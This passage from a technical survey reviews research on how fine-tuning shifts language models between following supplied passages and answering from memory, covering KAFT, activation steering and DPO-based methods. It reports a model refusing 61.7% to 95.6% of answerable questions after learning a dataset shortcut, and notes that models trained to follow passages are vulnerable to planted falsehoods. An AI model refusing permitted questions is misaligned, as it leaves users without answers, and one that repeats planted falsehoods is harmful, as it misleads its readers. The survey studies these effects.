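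Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to give less weight to anything marked as the user's text. They found that, with the template, the attention head that focused most on that text shifted attention to the assistant's side. When they scaled down the attention on everything except the user's text, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%. This was a little under half the gain from removing the template, so attention seems to explain part of the loss. The scaling also lowered the score on a test that requires arithmetic on facts from a passage, from 46.2 to 45.8.

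To address this, they labeled the training examples that depend on the user's text. They scored each response by how much attention a tuned model gave the user's text while producing it, then added a special marker to requests whose responses scored above a threshold. Only 10% to 23% of requests received the marker, depending on the dataset. After training, users can include the marker when they want the model to rely on the text they supply.

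The marker improved SQuAD scores in all nine combinations of model and training set, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT conversations had the largest gain on the hidden-sentence test, from 33.8% to 70.1%. Its rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, though this rating rose in six of the nine combinations. The marker does not indicate whether a passage is true, so someone still has to decide when to use it.

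A test of overcorrection should therefore keep the chat template the same before and after training, as well as the wording of the prompt.

### Tuning with and without passages

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether supplying relevant passages during instruction tuning helps. An earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), gives detailed results for three base models. Two copies of each model were trained on the same 29,000 examples. One copy's training data contained only requests and responses. The other's also included relevant passages just before the text they supported, but that copy was trained to predict only the responses.

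The table shows accuracy on a test in which passages conflict with the model's memory, and average accuracy across all eleven reading and question-answering tests. Both copies had access to passages in every test.

| Model | Conflict test: tuned without passages | Conflict test: tuned with passages | All tests: tuned without passages | All tests: tuned with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
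| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The gains on conflicts, 12 to 21 points, were two to three times the average gains. This fits the theory of Goyal and colleagues, in which examples without a passage push the model towards recall. But the table has no untuned models, so we can't tell whether passages raised adherence above its starting level or only limited a loss.

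Tuning with passages also made the models gradually forget facts they had known. If training also rewarded a model for predicting the passages, it recalled more from memory but relied less on the prompt. Developers may therefore struggle to get both good recall and good reading from one model. Lee and colleagues got better overall results by using two models, one for requests with a passage and one for requests without, than by training a single model on a mixture.

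### Is the ability lost or suppressed?

Restoring a model's ability to use passages would probably take substantial retraining if training had erased it, but a smaller adjustment might be enough if training had only reduced its influence. The recovery without chat templates favours the second possibility for finding a sentence. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) examines knowledge conflicts by looking inside base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

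Each false fact came in two versions. The terse version was one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The coherent version was a short passage with supporting details, such as Messi having joined the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Terse: base | Terse: tuned | Coherent: base | Coherent: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
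| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models less likely to follow a claim stated in a single bare sentence, lowering adherence by 41 to 50 points. The tuned models still used context, following coherent passages 88% to 99% of the time. Pandere and colleagues used no chat template, so the markers that Wang and colleagues studied cannot have caused the drop in adherence.

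Pandere and colleagues attribute the difference to the credibility of the coherent passages, but the two versions also differ in other ways that could explain it. The coherent version repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question. The terse version states the false sentence once, then starts the same sentence again for the model to complete. A base model may finish it with "basketball" just because it is continuing a repeated pattern, and tuning may weaken that tendency without changing how much the model relies on evidence.

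Every statement was also false, so rejecting it was correct. Pandere and colleagues warn that the tuned models could also reject true one-line updates, such as a search snippet that says only who now runs a company, but they did not test any.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers looked for the attention heads that determine which of the two answers it gives. Earlier research had identified "context heads", which push the model toward the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which push it toward the stored one. If tuning had rewired the model, different heads would matter afterwards, whereas gating would leave the same heads in play but change their strengths.

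The evidence mostly favours gating. For terse statements, eight or nine of each model's ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Only two or three heads per model switched between favouring context and favouring memory. The connections between components changed more. Pandere and colleagues listed the 50 most important connections before tuning and the 50 most important after it. Connections on both lists made up 61% of all those listed for Llama, 54% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen. They had decided in advance to count only a figure below 30% as rewiring.

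They also intervened on the heads directly. Suppressing the top five context heads in the base models lowered adherence to terse statements by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. In all 36 combinations of model and intervention, adherence moved in the direction they had predicted.

These interventions did not fully undo the effect of tuning, however. Suppressing the top memory heads raised the tuned models' adherence by 4 points in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 25 in Gemma, or about a tenth, a third and a half of what tuning had taken away. The heads clearly influence the choice, but tuning may have changed more than their strength.

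### Adjusting the balance without retraining

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, changed a model's preference by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state. They worked with four tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the internal state at the end of a question, once without a passage and once after a false passage that had changed the model's answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, and the adjustment is

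$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at one layer. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards answering from memory, and a negative one towards answering from the passage. The weights stay the same, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original behaviour exactly.

On passages altered by entity substitution, adjusting the models towards the passage raised adherence by 6 to 19 points, and in Qwen3-8B it rose from 36.7% to 56.0%. Adjusting them towards memory also worked, raising the share of remembered answers in Gemma-2-9B from 32.8% to 80.9%. A tuned model can therefore follow passages more than its ordinary answers show, but even with the adjustment, adherence never exceeded 66%. For Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening the evidence in the prompt had a larger effect than the adjustment. Without any adjustment, adherence rose from 49.4% to 73.5% at the highest of four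 levels of evidence.

The same direction helped on retrieval tests that Lou and colleagues had not used to find it. Scores rose by 5 to 20 points on RGB, whose documents contain planted errors, but by only 1 to 2.5 points on CRAG, which has long and sometimes outdated search results. When there was no conflict, moving the model towards the passage reduced its accuracy to between 86% and 92% on four sets of questions that it had answered perfectly.

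This is good evidence that the balance between memory and passages can be adjusted in tuned models. But Lou and colleagues did not compare models before and after training, so their results do not show that instruction tuning or noise-robustness training had shifted that balance.

The neuron-guided method in *Where Does Robustness Live?* does train against noise. It first looks for neurons (small units within each layer) that affect the answer when Llama-3-8B reads relevant or irrelevant passages. The initial search found 7,380 candidates for relevant passages and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 on both lists. Using relevant passages and handling irrelevant ones therefore seem to depend largely on the same neurons, which would make it hard to train one ability without affecting the other.

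The method uses 100 neurons for each kind of passage and 30 shared ones, and trains the model in two stages. The first stage updates only the irrelevant-passage neurons, to teach the model to stop without answering when no passage helps. The second teaches it to summarize the useful evidence in a noisy set of passages. This stage updates all three groups of neurons, along with the three layers where the irrelevant-passage and shared neurons are most concentrated.

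| Training | Average accuracy on five datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 62.1% |
| Suppression stage only | 61.2% |
| Extraction stage only | 66.4% |
| Both stages | 68.5% |

Training the model to stay silent made it slightly worse on all five datasets, and training it to extract evidence more than made up for the loss. When the passages contained the answer, the fully trained model also beat the untrained one by 8 to 11 points. Further training can therefore repair the side effects of suppression, at least when they are this small. But the lost answers may not have been cases of overcorrection, because the first stage teaches the model to stay silent, not to rely on its memory. The tests also did not separate passages that contradicted the model's memory from those that agreed with it.

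Neither method shows how noise-robustness training changes a model's use of correct passages. Applying both to a robustness-trained model and a control trained on gold passages could help answer this question. If a small adjustment along Lou and colleagues' direction made the robustness-trained model accept true corrections as often as the control, the noise in training would have suppressed the model's ability to use such corrections without destroying it.

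## Can the choice of training passages and labels prevent it?

Besides adjusting a model's internal state after training, a developer can try to balance memory and passages during training by choosing which passages to include and which answer the model should learn to give for each. Li and colleagues designed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) to do this. Its target answers raised adherence even in the runs without counterfactual passages, and the full method has a rule for every kind of passage.

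### How KAFT sets its targets

KAFT ranks the possible sources of an answer in a fixed order:

$$\text{relevant passage} > \text{parametric memory} > \text{irrelevant passage}$$

Two equations turn this order into training targets:

$$r = 1:\quad M'(c + q) = a$$
$$r = 0:\quad M'(c + q) = M(q)$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the fine-tuned one, and $c + q$ is the passage followed by the question. The label $r$ is 1 if the passage entails an answer $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The developer uses $r$ to pick the target, but $r$ isn't in the model's input, so the model has to infer relevance from the text.

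Building the training set takes four steps:

1. Ask the original model every question without a passage and record its answer, $M(q)$. The prompt includes sample questions that the model cannot answer, paired with "I don't know", to discourage guessing. If the model admits ignorance, the recorded answer is "unsure".
2. Sort the passages into relevant and irrelevant ones.
3. Make counterfactual copies of some relevant passages.
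4. Give each example the target for its type of passage.

One of Li and colleagues' examples asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. The answer is Hungary. The table adds an invented closed-book answer for the model, Poland.

| Passage | Target | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The true answer | "Hungary (from context)" |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the passage | "Russia (from context)" |
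| Irrelevant | The closed-book answer | "Poland (irrelevant context)" |
| None | The closed-book answer | "Poland (empty context)" |

To make the counterfactual passages, Li and colleagues prompted T5 XXL to "play a game of writing fake answers", with several examples, such as Somalia as the country the United States fought in the First World War. They discarded fake answers that were too long or too similar to the real one, and replaced the real answers in the passages with the rest.

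KAFT's published sampling weights work out to about 49% relevant passages, 5% counterfactual ones, and 46% irrelevant or missing ones. The weights also favour questions the model gets right from memory, so the closed-book answer is correct in about seven in ten of the examples with an irrelevant passage or none, and "unsure" in about one in ten. This limits how often KAFT trains a model to repeat its own mistakes, but doesn't stop it from happening.

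### Why a relevant passage must entail the answer

Suppose a search result describes Hungary's foreign policy but not the Warsaw Pact meeting. A filter that only looks for the word "Hungary" would mark the passage as relevant and set the target to "Hungary (from context)". The passage doesn't support that answer, so training rewards the model for recalling the answer from memory and attributing it to the passage.

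The opposite mistake, marking a gold passage as irrelevant, is worse because the target becomes "Poland (irrelevant context)" even though the answer in the passage is Hungary. Both mistakes push the model towards answering from memory, so they don't cancel out.

Li and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into sorting relevant passages from irrelevant ones. SQuAD 2.0 already included human judgements of whether each passage answers its question. For T-REx, a collection of facts matched to sentences, they mixed the sentence that states the fact with unrelated ones. TriviaQA was the hardest to sort because all of its passages come from a search system. They required a relevant passage to contain the answer and share words with the question, and used a separate model to check for entailment.

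The sorting was probably still imperfect. Each science question in the QASC dataset depends on two facts. Li and colleagues added one of them to the search results for each question, because the results often contained the other. When the other fact was missing, a passage marked as relevant held only half of the evidence. The entailment check on TriviaQA and human raters can also make mistakes.

KAFT's irrelevant passages include random ones from the same dataset and harder ones on the right topic. Training only on the random ones might teach a model to check only whether a passage is on topic.

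### What each ingredient does

To see what each type of training example contributes, Li and colleagues trained T5 XXL with a smaller share of counterfactual or irrelevant examples, in some runs a fifth of the usual rate or none. With fewer counterfactual examples, the model followed passages much less often when they contradicted its memory. With fewer irrelevant examples, it copied from irrelevant passages much more often. Each change had little effect on the other skill or on ordinary accuracy. Adding counterfactual passages made the models slightly worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, but this loss was small compared with the gain in following passages that contradicted their memory.

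This suggests that a developer can strengthen one skill without giving up much of the other. More of the usual training data did not have the same effect. UnifiedQA v2, a model of similar size trained on 20 question-answering datasets, did worse than KAFT on both tests.

However, the tests closely resembled the training data. Li and colleagues made the counterfactual passages for both with the same method, although they used different names in the test prompts. They took the irrelevant test passages from SQuAD 2.0, which was also in the training mix. So the results don't show how KAFT handles a long news report that corrects an outdated fact.

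Training on false answers could also make a model memorize them. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the models the TriviaQA training questions again without passages and counting how often they gave the fake answer. The largest increase was in T5 XL, from 6.1% before training to 7.2% after it. The rate rose from 0.6% to 0.7% in PaLM 540B and fell from 1.4% to 1.3% in PaLM 62B. The rates before training are above zero presumably because a model sometimes gives a plausible fake answer anyway. So the models barely memorized the false answers, at least when counterfactual passages made up about 5% of the mix. The test covers only closed-book answers, and training can make a model more likely to follow false passages without changing what it has memorized.

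### Adding altered passages and nothing else

Longpre and colleagues had already tried a simpler remedy. They kept their usual training set for T5, in which each question comes with the top search result. Whenever that result contained the answer, they added a copy of the example with another name in place of the answer, and made that name the target. This enlarged the training set by a quarter. The method required no closed-book answers and no relevance labels beyond a check that the result contained the answer.

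The table shows the memorization ratio on altered passages and the accuracy on unaltered gold passages, before and after the change.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match with gold passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, new, answer seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, new, answer not seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
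| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The right-hand column matters more for overcorrection because its passages are true. Training on false passages improved the model's use of true ones by 7.1 points on questions with unfamiliar answers and 4.4 points on NewsQA. The model lost 6 points on the training questions, which suggests that it had been answering some of them from memory even with a gold passage in the prompt.

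Many search results in the original training set lacked the answer, and this kind of noise should cause overcorrection. The altered passages seem to have counteracted it. But Longpre and colleagues did not train a control model on a quarter more ordinary examples, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. Every test passage also contained an answer, so a model that always copies a name from the passage would do well on this test, even though it would do badly on irrelevant passages. Li and colleagues consider weak robustness the main fault of this remedy.

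In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) also found that training on false passages can improve accuracy on ordinary questions. They trained small models to imitate a larger one using very few examples, pairing original passages with counterfactual versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They kept a counterfactual only if the larger model gave the intended new answer and assigned that answer a higher probability with the altered passage than without it. This check removes examples that the larger model could answer without reading the passage. T5 models trained on 32 pairs scored an average of 8.77 points higher on TriviaQA than models trained on original passages alone. Kehelella and Dutta were studying how to train with little data, so this average doesn't separate out passages that contradict the model's memory.

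The previous section described a similar addition to the Alpaca instruction data that lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. The results may differ because Longpre and colleagues, like Kehelella and Dutta, trained on both the original and altered versions of the same passages. With both versions in the training data, only the name in the text reliably indicated the target. Most Alpaca examples have no supporting text, and the altered passages added to them had no true counterparts.

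### Ready-made training sets

Counterfactual passages are now cheap to produce. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o invent a false answer to each question, write a reference text supporting it, and check the pair in a fresh conversation. This produced 29,000 usable examples for $77.83.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 examples made by entity substitution, about half from SQuAD and half from TriviaQA. The software draws replacements from a bank of 76,953 names and rejects any that already appear in the passage or differ greatly in length from the original. About 57% of the source questions made it into the set. Most of the rest had no suitable passage or an answer that wasn't a named entity, so the set leaves out explanations, yes-or-no answers and descriptions.

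Ju and colleagues leave training and testing to future work, so the set shows only that such data can be made in bulk. An AI agent did the research and drafted the paper, and the human authors supervised and corrected it.

The quality check was also limited. The software inspected 200 examples, all from the SQuAD half, and all of them passed. It only checked that the new name was present, the old name was gone, and the passage had changed without growing or shrinking too much. Two examples that the paper prints from the TriviaQA half have problems. In one, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In the other, the new answer to a question about the rufiyaa is Sri Lanka, but the excerpt from the altered passage still describes it as the currency of the Maldives, which may be a misprint. If the training set contains examples like the second, they train the model to give an answer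 that is neither true nor in the passage.

Faithfulness-QA also has no irrelevant passages. If KAFT's ablations carry over to current models, a model trained on this set alone should follow retrieved passages closely but handle irrelevant ones poorly. The set does include the original version of every passage, so each altered passage has a true counterpart.

### Mixing helpful and unhelpful material

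The same problem arises outside question answering. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied models fine-tuned with solved examples in the prompt. For a translation task, the prompt might contain up to five translated sentences followed by the one to translate. They compared two common ways to choose the examples and then combined them:

- With random examples, the models gained little from a closely related example at test time. When one was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples in the prompt.
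- With the most similar examples, the models made good use of related material, but most of them did worse when nothing similar was available.
- With a contrastive mix, the models did well across the whole range. Some training prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. The mix also included a few paraphrases of the target sentence with the correct translation.

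Malu and colleagues tracked these habits during training. Models trained with random examples made steadily less use of related examples, while those trained with similar examples learned less of the task itself and were more prone to copying. To test for copying, the researchers paired each example sentence with another sentence's translation and measured whether the model's output resembled the wrong translation paired with the closest example.

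Training with random examples resembles training on irrelevant passages with a true target, since in both cases the model can reduce its loss only by relying on its weights. Training with similar examples resembles training on gold passages alone. The result, which includes a control trained with no examples in the prompt, therefore supports the proposed cause of overcorrection. It also suggests putting good and bad passages in the same prompt, as RAAT does. But the parallel is incomplete, because the examples in these prompts were correct and nothing in the prompts contradicted a fact that the model remembered. The tasks were translation, writing database queries and turning requests into formal commands.

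For question answering, the source of the good and bad passages also matters. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, trained models to answer when the passage was sufficient and say "I don't know" when it wasn't. In one run, the sufficient passages came with questions that need several facts and the insufficient ones with questions that need a single fact. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61.7% of the single-fact questions even when the passage answered them, up from 6.0% before training. When they swapped the sources, it refused 95.6% of the answerable questions that need several facts. It had apparently learned to recognize the dataset instead of checking the evidence. When every training question came with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage, it refused 7.7% of the answerable single-fact questions and 10.6% of the answerable questions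 that need several facts.

These errors are refusals, not overcorrection, and the effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B. But the same shortcut could affect KAFT-style training. If the irrelevant passages all came from one source, the model could learn to answer from memory whenever a passage looked like it came from that source. KAFT reduces this risk by drawing both relevant and irrelevant passages from each of its four datasets. Combining Faithfulness-QA with irrelevant passages from elsewhere would reintroduce the risk.

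*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that the training mix matters. Each of its 1,000 test questions has four versions, with no hint, a wrong hint, a correct hint or an irrelevant text. The hints look like search snippets, forum replies or notes from an answer key. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B after different kinds of training on separate questions.

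| Training | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Preference training, wrong hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Preference training, all four versions | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all four versions | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one response over another. Of the two runs that used it, the one trained only on wrong hints resisted wrong hints almost exactly as well as the one trained on the balanced mix, but its accuracy with correct hints was 23.6 points lower. Both runs had the same objective and budget, so this difference comes from the examples.

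After training on wrong hints alone, the model did 14.5 points worse with a correct hint than with no hint, so the correct hint turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 14.5% of questions. The model seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint suggested. This differs from overcorrection, since a model that fell back on its memory would have scored about 71%. The damage also depended on the model. Qwen3-4B scored 95.4% with correct hints after training on wrong hints alone, compared with 98.1% after the balanced mix.

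A balanced mix did not always prevent the problem. With ordinary fine-tuning on all four versions, Llama's accuracy with correct hints still fell from 78.5% to 73.5%. Part of this drop may be a general decline, because accuracy without a hint also fell by 2 points.

Sun and colleagues also built their training set from questions that the model answered correctly without a hint and incorrectly with a wrong hint. For these questions, a correct hint agrees with the answer the model would give anyway. The balanced mix therefore helps preserve the model's use of correct hints in general, but does not train it to accept hints that correct its own answers.

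### Where the labels come from

KAFT's main practical drawback is that every model needs its own training set. The target for an irrelevant passage is the original model's own answer, so a developer who switches models has to ask the new model all the questions again. Li and colleagues also wrote separate prompts for different models. The relevance labels don't depend on the model, so they can be reused, but they take a lot of work to get right.

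Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version that produces the closed-book answers during training. For each irrelevant passage, the software would run the current model twice, once with the passage and once without. It would hold the answer without the passage fixed and train the model to give that same answer when the passage is present. This would require no stored answers, but it would take more computation. The targets would also change as the model changes, so any damage fine-tuning did to the model's memory would carry over into them.

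*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* replaces some of the labelling with a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether a statement contradicts the model's memory. The method marks the contradicting statements, then fine-tunes the model to pay attention to them. On single-step questions from ConFiQA, a test with counterfactual passages, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 49.0% of the time before training and 91.7% after. The classifier doesn't detect whether the statement or the model's memory is wrong, so the method draws attention to false statements as readily as to true corrections.

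KAFT has the same weakness. For every relevant passage, its training label is the passage's answer, even when that answer is false. The model therefore learns to always follow a passage that answers the question over its own memory, which leaves it vulnerable to planted falsehoods.

Alternatively, *DisentQA* (2022) trains a model to give one answer from the passage and another from memory. A user can then see when they differ, and the model never has to present a false claim as its only answer. But the answer meant to come from memory still changed with the passage. With no passage, the best version's answers from memory were 3.5 points more accurate than those of a model trained only to answer closed-book, which scored 27.7%. With random passages, the best version's accuracy was slightly lower.

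Li and colleagues propose a longer ranking, in which only some sources outrank the model's memory. An official register might rank above memory and an anonymous forum below it. Training would then need examples from both kinds of source and some way for the model to tell them apart.

A developer could also avoid false text by training on real passages that correct the model. When Kortukov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the passage contradicted the model's memory on about 10% of TriviaQA questions. The training set that Ju and colleagues started from has 87,041 TriviaQA questions, so a similar model might have around 8,700 conflicts, minus those whose passages fail the entailment check. KAFT's relevant examples must already include some conflicts like these, because its models don't know every answer. But many of these conflicts would involve weak memories, so training on them might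 do little for facts that a model knows well and that have since changed. Passages reporting such changes would be the best training material, but they are scarce. Walters, Chen and Toni's test has only 225.

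## Can training on pairs of good and bad answers correct both errors?

The recipes in the previous section mostly train the model to imitate one target answer per example. Raising the target's probability lowers the combined probability of all other answers, but the example doesn't identify any particular mistake to avoid. If the passage reports Biden's withdrawal and the target is "Harris", nothing labels "Biden" or "Mark Kelly" as an error. Preference training uses both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

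### Direct preference optimization

Most preference training for retrieval uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO learns from the pairs directly. For one pair, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w) - \beta\,g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

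- The prompt $x$ contains the passages and the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability an answer has under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before preference training.
- The gain $g(y)$ measures how much more probable the answer $y$ has become since then. It is negative if the answer has become less probable.
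- $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss.
- The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

When training starts, both gains are 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of "Harris" and halves that of "Biden". Then $\sigma$ rises to 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41. Each update is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

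The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it would also be 0.41 if "Harris" became half as probable and "Biden" an eighth as probable. Other answers would then gain the probability these two lost. Fine-tuning on the good answers first should reduce this risk, because they then start out likely.

### The three kinds of pair in KnowPO

Zhang and colleagues designed KnowPO around contextual ignorance (disregarding a useful passage) and contextual overinclusion (taking an answer from the wrong text). These two errors produce three kinds of pair:

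| Passages in the prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One names Harris | "Harris" | "Biden", from memory | Ignorance |
| One names Harris | "Harris" | "Mark Kelly", from the passage | Overinclusion |
| None answers the question | "Biden", from memory | "Humphrey", from a passage | Overinclusion |

Training on the first kind penalizes overcorrection. Training on only the third kind would teach robustness to noise, with nothing to discourage overcorrection.

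The training data come from SQuAD 2.0, with about 11,000 conflict examples and 7,700 examples in which no passage helps. Each conflict prompt has four passages. One contains an answer that differs from the model's closed-book answer, one is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question, and two are on other topics. The other prompts contain two passages on the question's topic and two random ones. Zhang and colleagues use the model's closed-book answers as the rejected answers for ignorance. For overinclusion, they ask GPT-4 to pick a plausible wrong answer from the text.

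Every answer also follows a standard sentence template. An answer from memory begins by stating that the supplied knowledge does not answer the question. The rejected answer in an ignorance pair therefore names Biden and also falsely claims that the passages do not answer the question, so the pair also trains the model to judge relevance.

The model first learns to imitate the good answers, then learns from the pairs with DPO. The table shows adherence and robustness on held-out SQuAD 2.0 questions as percentages. Robustness here means repeating the closed-book answer when no passage helps.

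| Training | Baichuan2-7B: adherence | Baichuan2-7B: robustness | Llama2-13B: adherence | Llama2-13B: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
| KAFT | 58.8 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 34.3 |
| KnowPO, imitation only | 71.1 | 36.5 | 76.0 | 42.9 |
| KnowPO, pairs only | 69.4 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 42.9 |
| KnowPO, both stages | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |
| KnowPO, both stages, answer lengths unmatched | 54.5 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 |

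The full method improved both adherence and robustness, and beat KAFT on both. But training on the pairs accounts for only part of its lead. In Baichuan2, more than half of the lead in adherence and almost nine-tenths of the lead in robustness were already there after the imitation stage. KAFT also trains by imitation, so this part of the lead must come from differences in the training examples or settings. In Llama2, adding the pairs raised adherence by less than 0.2 points on this test, but by almost 7 points on KNOT, another conflict test.

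Robustness also stayed low. After both stages, Baichuan2 still changed its closed-book answer on 61% of the questions for which no passage helped. On medical questions, which were not part of KnowPO's training, its adherence rose from 58.7% to 96.2%, but its robustness rose only from 10.7% to 24.1%. The imitation stage again produced nearly all of both gains.

Before training, Baichuan2 was less likely to follow a passage on RGB when it assigned a higher probability to its own answer. KnowPO weakened this tendency but did not remove it. KnowPO may therefore help a model follow passages that correct outdated answers, even when the model assigns those answers a high probability. However, this result does not test that directly, because every conflict passage in this version of RGB is false.

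### Two ways to produce overcorrection

Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio of ignorance pairs, which favour the passage, to irrelevant-passage pairs, which favour memory, from 5:1 to 1:5. As the share that favoured memory grew, Baichuan2 followed passages less and resisted noise more. Raising the share of ignorance pairs above half made the model only slightly better at following passages, while its resistance to noise fell at an increasing rate, so the team settled on 1:1.

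Overcorrection should produce this pattern, which varies with the mix of training pairs. It is harder to tell which pairs cause it, because a larger share of one kind means a smaller share of the other. Adherence may have dropped because the model saw more examples of rejecting passages, or because it saw fewer examples of accepting them.

The second demonstration was a side effect of formatting. Before Zhang and colleagues standardized the sentences, answers from memory were usually longer than answers from passages, and DPO tends to favour longer answers. Without the standard sentences, Baichuan2's adherence was 54.5% instead of 80.6%, and its robustness was 43.5% instead of 38.8%. Preference training had undone much of what the model learned by imitation, leaving its adherence 16.6 points lower than after imitation alone.

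In both models and on all three general tests, the faulty version scored 13.5 to 26.3 points lower on adherence and 4.7 to 8.0 points higher on robustness than the version with matched lengths. A developer who looked only at robustness would have judged the faulty version better.

Neither experiment meets the strict definition of overcorrection. The adherence rate mixes true and false passages, and it does not separate remembered answers from refusals. Zhang and colleagues say the length bias can also encourage refusals. Still, the difference in length between the answers in the training pairs did not justify the model's lower reliance on passages.

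### How much do the rejected answers add?

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report a much larger benefit from training on pairs. Their method rewards only adherence to the passage, and each training passage contains at least one falsehood. The preferred response reasons from the passage to a false answer, while the rejected response, which they call "stubborn", reasons from the real facts. In one example, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, the model should answer "Željko Komšić", not "Charles III".

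The table shows adherence on single-fact questions from ConFiQA, the benchmark they built for this purpose.

| Model | Original | Imitation of the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Bi and colleagues conclude that imitation does not teach a general habit of following the context. But their imitation training changed the models so little that it may have been too weak. By contrast, KnowPO's imitation stage raised adherence on SQuAD 2.0 by 23 to 28 points.

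The gains from DPO carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where adherence reached 89% to 98%. Without passages, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by about 2 points at most, so the models did not become noticeably less truthful when they answered from memory. This test doesn't measure whether passages could mislead the models more easily after training, and the training data included no case in which a model should answer from memory instead of the passage.

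Sun and colleagues provide a better comparison between imitation and pairs, because two of their training runs used the same prompts and good answers, and only the DPO run added rejected answers. Qwen3-4B resisted wrong hints about equally well after both, with 81.0% accuracy after imitation and 80.7% after DPO. With correct hints, it scored 96.7% and 98.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B, adding rejected answers raised accuracy by 1.4 points with wrong hints and 6.5 points with correct ones. So the rejected answers helped mainly by preserving the models' use of good evidence, which learning to resist wrong hints can harm.

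In each pair, the good answer was normally the model's own response without a hint, and the bad one was its response to a wrong hint. Sun and colleagues attached the same two responses to all four versions of the prompt, so only the hint changed. When they replaced these matched pairs with random ones, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with wrong hints fell from 80.7% to 72.7%.

### Why standard DPO might fail in a conflict

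Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) give three arguments in *RPO* for doubting that DPO suits retrieval at all. They are mainly concerned with models that follow a false passage when their memory is right.

DPO keeps the model close to its frozen copy, so if that copy is strongly biased towards whatever the passage contains, DPO also preserves that bias.

The derivation of DPO includes a normalizing term that depends on the prompt and is impractical to compute. This term cancels if both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. But here the closed-book answer responds to a prompt without passages, and the other answer responds to a prompt with them, so the terms differ and remain in the loss.

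KnowPO avoids this problem by using the prompt that contains the passages for both answers. Yan and colleagues object that the remembered answer may then start out too improbable for training to make it the more likely one. Suppose the passage's answer has a log-probability 8 higher than the remembered answer's, and training can change each by at most 3. Training can then narrow the gap only to 2, so the model still gives the passage's answer.

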